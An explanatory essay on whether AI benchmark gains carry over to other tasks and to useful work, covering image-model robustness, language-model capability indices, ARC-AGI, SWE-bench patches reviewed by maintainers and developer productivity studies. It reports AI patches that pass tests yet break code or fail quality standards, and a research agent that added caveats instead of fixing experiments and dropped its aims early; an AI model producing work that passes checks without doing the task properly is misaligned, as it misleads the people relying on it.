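Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only approach that helped with several kinds of natural change, and the benefit was small. On the replicated ImageNet test, a model trained on 11,000 image classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and models trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. Quantity alone wasn't enough, since another model, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below the line.

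High effective robustness can also come with too large a loss of accuracy. Models trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image lay an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test that used the worst of several nearly identical video frames. But for one standard design, models with this training were 8.5 points less accurate on the video test than the model without it. They lay above the line only because their accuracy on the original test had fallen so far.

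### Where the line fails

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments was detecting breast cancer in tissue samples. The researchers trained models on samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another, where staff stained and photographed the tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation. As with the eye-disease models, accuracy on the original test was almost no help in choosing a model for the new setting.

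In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real-world datasets on which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse on changed data. They point out that researchers often choose which models to study by their accuracy on the original data, and so discard the models that would reveal this reversal.

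Errors in the training labels are one possible reason that gains fail to carry over, according to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024). To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to rely on features unrelated to the class. If those features behave differently in new data, fitting the original data more closely can lead to more errors on the new data. Shortcuts can make this worse, because a model that has learned one may neglect the harder features that define the class.

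### ImageNet progress and practical tasks

The experiments on changed data kept the same task, but Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) changed the task too in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They took 19 model designs with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% and trained each one further on six practical tasks, adjusting the training settings for each design. Experts had collected the images for purposes such as monitoring wildlife or screening for disease.

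Across all 19 designs, those that scored higher on ImageNet tended to do better on the practical tasks. But among designs that scored above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship nearly disappeared. The table gives the slope for these designs, which is the average share of an ImageNet gain that carried over.

| Practical task | Share carried over | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in cells | 29% | 0.26 |
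| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 11% | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 5% | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 2% | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1% | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0% | 0.05 |

These slopes are uncertain because they are based on so few designs. The published correlations imply a standard error of roughly 25 percentage points or more for the protein task and 15 for the camera traps, so the true share for either task could be zero or 40%. The standard errors for the other four tasks are under 10 points, so a large share is unlikely. The tasks also use different scoring rules, which makes a point on one hard to compare with a point on ImageNet.

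Fang and colleagues used the leaderboards of public competitions to check whether scores had stopped rising because the models had reached the best possible result. For eye disease, there was still room to improve. The winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the doctors, while one of the researchers' ordinary models, ResNet-50, reached 0.896 after they gave it more training images, larger images and more varied distortions of them. ResNet-152, a deeper version with a better ImageNet score, did no better, reaching 0.890 with the same changes.

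An earlier study by Simon Kornblith and others had found consistent gains on 12 other image collections. Fang and colleagues traced all 12 to the web, where ImageNet's pictures also came from. Progress on ImageNet may therefore have carried over much better to other web pictures than to images from microscopes and clinics. This comparison covers only model designs. A model trained on a much larger and more varied set of images did better on the camera-trap photographs, which agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding on varied data.

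### Why language-model scores rise together

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 base models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then looked for principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

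The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores across the eight benchmarks, and the first three together captured about 97%. If the benchmarks had been unrelated and varied equally, each component would have captured an eighth. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while the next two gave more weight to reasoning and to programming.

Much of this pattern comes from the scale of training. Within a family of models that one developer trained in a similar way, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing used:

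*S* = θ log *C* + ν,

where *S* is the component and *C* is the amount of computing. The numbers θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more from the same computing. Ruan and colleagues used these components to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and report that the prediction was accurate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, goes further and gives each model a single number. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A model with capability *C* should score

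σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) keeps the result between 0 and 100%. The number *a* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. At *C* = *D* the model scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and estimated a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with *a* = 2 and *D* = 2, that improvement would raise the score from 39% to 79%. On a harder one with *D* = 4, it would raise the score only from 1% to 6%. The second gain is only 13% of the first, even though the example assumes that the same improvement in ability produced both. A small share is therefore weak evidence of narrow training when one of the tests is far too hard or far too easy for the models.

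A single capability number for each model fits benchmark scores reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. The capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and don't believe it fully describes a model.

The number of factors depends on which models and tests the researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses newer benchmarks and finds that the first component captures only about half the variation. A smaller second component, at the edge of statistical significance, separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models do relatively well at agent tasks and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics.

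### Why correlation doesn't show transfer

These correlations compare different models, whereas a developer wants to know what happens when one model gets better at one thing. Suppose three developers with small, medium and large budgets each spend half their budget on coding data and half on mathematics data, and neither kind of data helps with the other subject. Their models score 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 35, 55 and 75 on mathematics, so the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. If the medium developer then buys more coding data and raises its model's coding score to 80, we would expect from the correlation a mathematics score of 75, but the model still gets 55.

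Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in which Claude models scored higher than predicted from the index on SWE-bench Verified and lower on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

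The range of models compared also affects the correlation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI also points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. In the ImageNet comparison, the trend was clear across all 19 designs, but the results were compatible with almost no relationship among the better ones. A customer choosing between this year's leading models is likewise comparing only the better ones.

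### Rankings after equal training

Model rankings differ between benchmarks partly because some models are better prepared for a given test than others. Earlier experiments by Hardt's group showed that newer models lost most of their advantage on two benchmarks once every model received the same practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before each test, they trained every model on that benchmark's practice material.

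*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* measures agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average τ was 0.52, according to a blog post by Zhang (2026), so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. With it, τ rose to 0.76, according to a summary of the paper, so they agreed on 88%. The share of pairs they ordered differently therefore fell by half.

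Within a family of related models, agreement became nearly perfect. Zhang and colleagues report that the table of scores also became close to rank one. In a rank-one table, each score is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark, so every benchmark ranks the models in the same order.

This supports the idea that language models have a general potential to learn, which ordinary benchmark scores partly hide. It doesn't show that training on one task improves performance on another, because each model was trained separately for each of the 24 benchmarks.

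The method is also useful mainly to companies that plan to train a model on their own data and want to know which one will respond best. Most customers will use a model as it comes, so they care about what it can do now, including whatever its developer chose to prepare it for.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

A more direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one task and test it on others before and after. The results depend partly on the training method. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce worked answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from rewards for its own answers.

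*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with four cards. The researchers trained it under one rule for the value of the jack, queen and king and tested it under another. In the navigation task, they changed how the model had to give directions. Both methods improved performance under the original rules. Under the changed rules, reinforcement learning still improved performance, but supervised training made the model worse than it was before training.

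These are small changes to a familiar task, so the experiment tests whether the model learned the method or only the examples, not whether the card game helps with a subject such as chemistry. Supervised training was still useful because it taught the model to answer in a format the grader could parse, which reinforcement learning then relied on.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most of those with strong mathematics scores had gained little outside mathematics. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved on other kinds of task, while the copy trained on worked solutions often lost general ability.

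This is probably because worked solutions come from another source, and training on them shifts the model towards that source's style on every task, whereas reinforcement learning builds on answers the model could already produce. If so, the losses are partly a side effect of narrow supervised training, and mixing in other material might reduce them. The losses can also occur within one subject. The coding models trained for SWE-bench carried over at most 23% of their gain to four other coding tests.

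These experiments don't cover the largest models, whose developers use reinforcement learning on many subjects at once.

### The ARC-AGI series

Epoch AI suggests telling the deep world from the contingent one by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it follows the general pattern. ARC Prize designs its ARC-AGI tests to be unfamiliar to models, so the move from version 2 to version 3 provides a rough form of this check.

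ARC-AGI-2 consists of fixed puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. By February 2026, the best result was 84.6% of puzzles solved. In March, ARC Prize launched version 3, which consists of games without instructions. These are the games on which GPT-6 Astra later got its two very different scores. The best model at launch scored under 1%, but by September Astra had reached 62.7% in the common harness.

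The version 3 score also depends on how efficiently a model plays, so the fall from 84.6% to under 1% doesn't mean that models lost nearly all of one ability. Suppose, to simplify, that the score were the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model uses. A model that finished every game but took five times as many actions as a person would score 20%, the same as a model that finished one game in five as efficiently as a person and none of the others. The version 2 score doesn't penalise correct solutions for being slow.

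A low score at launch may also reflect how people choose new benchmarks. ImageNet-A, one of the tests in the study by Taori and colleagues, contains only photographs that a model called ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, and scores rose steeply among stronger models. Any test made of tasks that current models fail will tend to produce scores near zero at first and then a rapid rise. Epoch AI suspects that a milder form of this selection affects benchmarks in general, since those on which the top models do badly attract the most attention.

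A high score on fixed puzzles was a poor guide to efficient play in unfamiliar games a month later, as sceptics can fairly point out. The best score on those games under common conditions then rose by more than 60 points in about six months, which those who expect broad progress can fairly cite as evidence that the weakness didn't last. But neither result measures transfer, because the best scores belong to different models, and developers knew the format of version 3 from March onwards and could have built similar games for training. Testing the same models on another kind of interactive task would show how much of the rise was specific to these games, but nobody had published such a test.

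### The sceptical case

Some critics doubt that benchmark gains reflect general ability at all. They object that developers build their models around known tests, and they point out that few benchmark authors have checked whether high scores correlate with success at anything people need done. A task that requires intelligence in a person also may not require it in a machine. Chess programs, for example, beat world champions but can't do anything else.

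Their best experimental evidence comes from models that solve a problem in one form and fail in another. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained the language model BERT on logic puzzles generated by a program. It was almost perfect on new puzzles from the same program. On puzzles from a second program, which covered the same range of problems but generated them differently, its accuracy fell sharply and was near chance on the hardest. The model had learned statistical patterns in the first program's puzzles rather than the rules of logic.

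However, the general factor also predicts results that were not used to calculate it and that developers presumably did not plan for. For example, Ruan and colleagues forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent. Simple question-and-answer tests would have been little use for this forecast if benchmark scores reflected only preparation for each test. In addition, BERT is a small model from 2018 that learned from one narrow set of puzzles, while current models have learned from an enormous variety of them.

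That variety doesn't settle the argument, because developers would also rely on it to make progress in the contingent world. If they can put almost every useful task into the training data, their models will improve at almost everything, even if each task teaches little about the others. The two sides would then agree about current scores but disagree about tasks that nobody has built training data for yet. On the sceptics' view, developers would have to pay for training data for each of those tasks separately, and progress on them would slow if investment slowed.

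### Conditions that favour transfer

Gains carry over best when the second task makes the same demands as the benchmark, and labels such as "bug fixing" are a poor guide to those demands. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks, two for fixing bugs and three for adding features. They measured how widely each reference solution spread through a project, how much code it added relative to what it removed, and how central and complex the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks, including pairs with the same label, differed on at least two of these three measures.

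The three feature benchmarks set quite different tasks. FEA-Bench requires new components and provides their names. FeatBench requires changes to existing functions and provides no such hints. FeatureBench removes working code and requires the model to restore the missing behaviour. A model could improve at filling in a named function without improving at deciding where a change belongs. Shayanfar and colleagues recommend that a software team compare benchmark tasks with its own past changes before relying on a score. This is a sensible precaution, but they haven't shown that gains carry over better from benchmarks whose tasks more closely match the team's changes.

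Whether a gain carries over also depends on what produced it. More computing power raised scores across benchmarks in the model families that Ruan and colleagues studied, and only training on more varied images reliably helped image models handle natural changes in their input. Training on one narrow task has the weakest record, particularly when the model learns by copying worked answers. A customer who knows that a new model is larger or learned from broader data therefore has more reason to expect gains elsewhere than one who knows only that its score on one benchmark has risen.

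Past relationships between tests are also most reliable while developers keep using similar methods. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example of how they can stop holding, in a study of whether a model's correct answers to easy questions can predict its ability on harder ones. A language model compared the written solutions of new models with those of models from the previous six months. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, using this comparison cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model matched the old average.

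The method did much worse when the first reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems at length, appeared in early 2025. Comparisons based on models from late 2024 underestimated them. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the simple average in four of the ten periods tested. A change in training can therefore make ability on harder tasks rise faster, not just slower, than past results suggest.

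## Whether higher scores mean more useful work

A model can do well on many tests and still make little difference to the people who use it. Most of the evidence on whether high scores lead to useful work comes from programming, because software projects record every proposed change and its outcome. When project maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, they rejected more than half. At one company, developers doubled the number of changes they proposed, but their colleagues checked a smaller share of them.

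A model can do less useful work than its benchmark score suggests for several reasons. Leaked questions, targeted training or a lenient grader may have inflated the score, so the model is worse at the tested task than it looks. A fresh test with a careful grader would show this. The score may also be accurate while the test leaves out part of the job, such as writing code that other people can maintain. Experts will then reject work that passes the test. Or the model may do its part well while the work waits for something else, such as a person to review it. In that case, experts accept the work, but finished products don't arrive much faster.

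### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

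Researchers can check in several ways whether tasks measure the intended ability. Content validity means that the tasks cover every important part of the ability, and predictive validity means that the score predicts later performance. Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, but not with scores on tests of different abilities. Donald Campbell, who also formulated Campbell's law, set out this last check with D. W. Fiske in 1959.

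A benchmark can support one claim about a model but not another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but a less clearly valid test of logical reasoning. They also point out that AIME, a contest that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers to see how often benchmark authors deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

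| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The exact percentages deserve little weight because when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

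A benchmark may still be good even if its authors gave no evidence that it is valid. Testing whether its scores predict useful work requires comparing them with work that people accept or use.

### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

In an open-source project, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. SWE-bench Verified replaces the maintainer's decision with automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 tasks.

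Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier and hid who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR's averages imply that they accepted only about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

METR then divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model would score 100% if its patches did as well as the human ones. On this scale, the models averaged roughly 33%, compared with 58% on the benchmark, a gap of 24 points with a standard error of 2.7. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human patches' 68% acceptance rate, which is about 13 points either way because it is based on only 47 patches. Across that range, the gap would still be about 16 to 30 points.

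This gap comes from what the tests don't check. Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were too low in quality, for example because they ignored the project's conventions. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because the same patches went through both the tests and the maintainers' review, and a model that had memorised the project's own fix would probably have passed both.

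It is less clear whether improvements on the benchmark carried over. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers accepted hardly changed. Many of the newly passing patches were poor code. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, code quality improved but the number passing rose only from 60 to 63, so the benchmark score reflected little of that progress. Over all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore strong evidence that the benchmark overstated the number of acceptable patches, but weak evidence that it overstated the rate of progress.

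METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. A small check supported this, finding that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 tasks. If tests reject valid patches more often than that, as OpenAI's audit of the harder tasks suggests, METR's figures understate how many patches maintainers would accept.

Running more tests would catch some of the bad patches. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project changed as part of its own fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three older coding tools. Of these patches, 7.8% failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points on average.

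The researchers then had a language model write tests to reveal differences in behaviour between each patch and the human fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches. A different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong. In a sample of 77 such patches, the researchers judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch was also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

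METR's maintainers rejected about 60% of passing patches, well above even the 31% figure. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different patches, but it suggests that maintainers also object to things that no test of a program's behaviour would detect.

Cognition designed FrontierCode to include those things in the score, using criteria from project maintainers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a merge. In one task, the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, but the two parts could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. The maintainer had made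 this a reason to reject the patch.

When Cognition launched FrontierCode in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These scores depend on what each maintainer considers unacceptable, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. FrontierCode is a more valid test of acceptable code than SWE-bench, but its scores partly reflect each maintainer's taste.

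### Research without a fixed score

A test can leave out even more of a job when the worker has to decide what counts as success. AI agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks with a fixed metric to improve, such as the efficiency of training a small language model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* whether agents could also answer a research question that has no such metric.

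An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and full internet access to write its own paper on each question. The original papers' findings weren't public, so the agent couldn't have looked them up or learned them in training. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

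The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors graded its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and rejected both. It had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When automatic reviewers criticised a draft, it added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model-usage budget unspent. The authors repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's own coding software, and found nearly all the same problems.

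This is evidence that engineering benchmarks leave out an important part of research, judging whether an experiment is good enough to settle a question. Leaked answers could hardly have affected the result. But two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. They had also worked on their questions for months, and no human researchers attempted them in the same six days. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agent's papers were too poor for this to matter, and they have published the reviews so other experts can check. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

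### Developers using AI at work

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to see whether people get more done. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task, so they couldn't save the tools for the easy ones. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. The result surprised METR partly because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves.

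The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. METR reported in 2026 that developers had probably become faster with newer tools, but that it couldn't measure this reliably in its follow-up because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole company over a longer period, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

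Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level increased output 1.46-fold. Two other methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

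Although the company had turned a measure into a target, the records suggest that the developers didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and output rose when each developer started using AI rather than when the company announced the goal. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, but the share that undid an earlier change didn't rise.

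These checks make crude gaming unlikely, but they don't show that the extra code was worth having. Bug fixes rose faster than other changes, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Spending on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold per pull request. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. In code from before 2022, adopting AI raised output by a statistically insignificant 12%, compared with 44% in newer code. This may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, didn't benefit.

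Three leading models came out during the study, but the researchers couldn't tell whether better models led to more work, because developers were using AI more each month anyway. They also tested a date in August 2025 when no model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real release dates. The study therefore shows that AI tools probably raised output at this company, but not that a higher benchmark score would raise it further.

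### When the work waits for people

Suppose that writing code takes up a share *w* of the work behind a software release, and AI makes that part *s* times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *w* + *w*/*s*).

If writing code takes 36% of the working time (*w* = 0.36) and AI makes that part 2.8 times faster (*s* = 2.8), the work as a whole gets 1.3 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the whole would be only about 1.6 times faster, however high the model scored on coding tests.

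Those values roughly match the finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. A bottleneck could explain the gap, but so could extra activity of little value. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much of the additional code was good enough to release.

He and colleagues have clearer evidence of a bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. With the growth in volume, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with an automatic AI review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than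 other changes of similar size by the same developer.

The company kept up partly by checking less. This may cause problems later, because some faults take months to appear and counts of merged and reversed changes can miss them. AI review might also ease the bottleneck, but the benefit would then depend on how well models review code, which a test of writing code doesn't measure.

Human review hasn't fallen as much everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects, where people kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after controlling for who contributed them. Reviewers there may have been under less pressure, because only 17% of pull requests had traceable AI use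 by the end, compared with about 90% at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### When benchmarks understate usefulness

Scores can also understate what people can get from AI. Benchmarks usually give one model one attempt at each question, whereas a customer can use several models and try again. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, had 21 models answer the questions from 16 benchmarks ten times each. They estimate that a perfect selector, which sends each question to the model most likely to get it right, would reduce errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model. If the selector could also choose the best of several answers, the reduction would be 82%.

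The 82% refers to errors, although the paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. With the perfect selector and one attempt, average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 88.8%, which removes only 36% of all errors. The 54% is higher because it gives equal weight to benchmarks on which the best model was already nearly perfect. Reaching 82% also requires a judge that is free and never wrong. Programmers with thorough tests can come close to this, but the maintainers' decisions show how much ordinary tests miss. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models.

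A strict grader can also reject useful work, as OpenAI found in both of its SWE-bench audits. METR's study also put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human contributors normally get comments and revise their patches. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the faults maintainers found, so it doesn't treat the low acceptance rate as evidence of a basic limit on what the models can do.

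A patch that a maintainer rejects may still save time if it needs only a small correction. METR asked the maintainers how close each patch was to something they would merge, then recalculated the results, counting a patch as a pass if it was at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their benchmark scores. Most of the gap therefore doesn't come from minor complaints about nearly finished work. METR suggests that it would be more realistic to compare how long people and AI agents take to produce a finished patch, including revisions.
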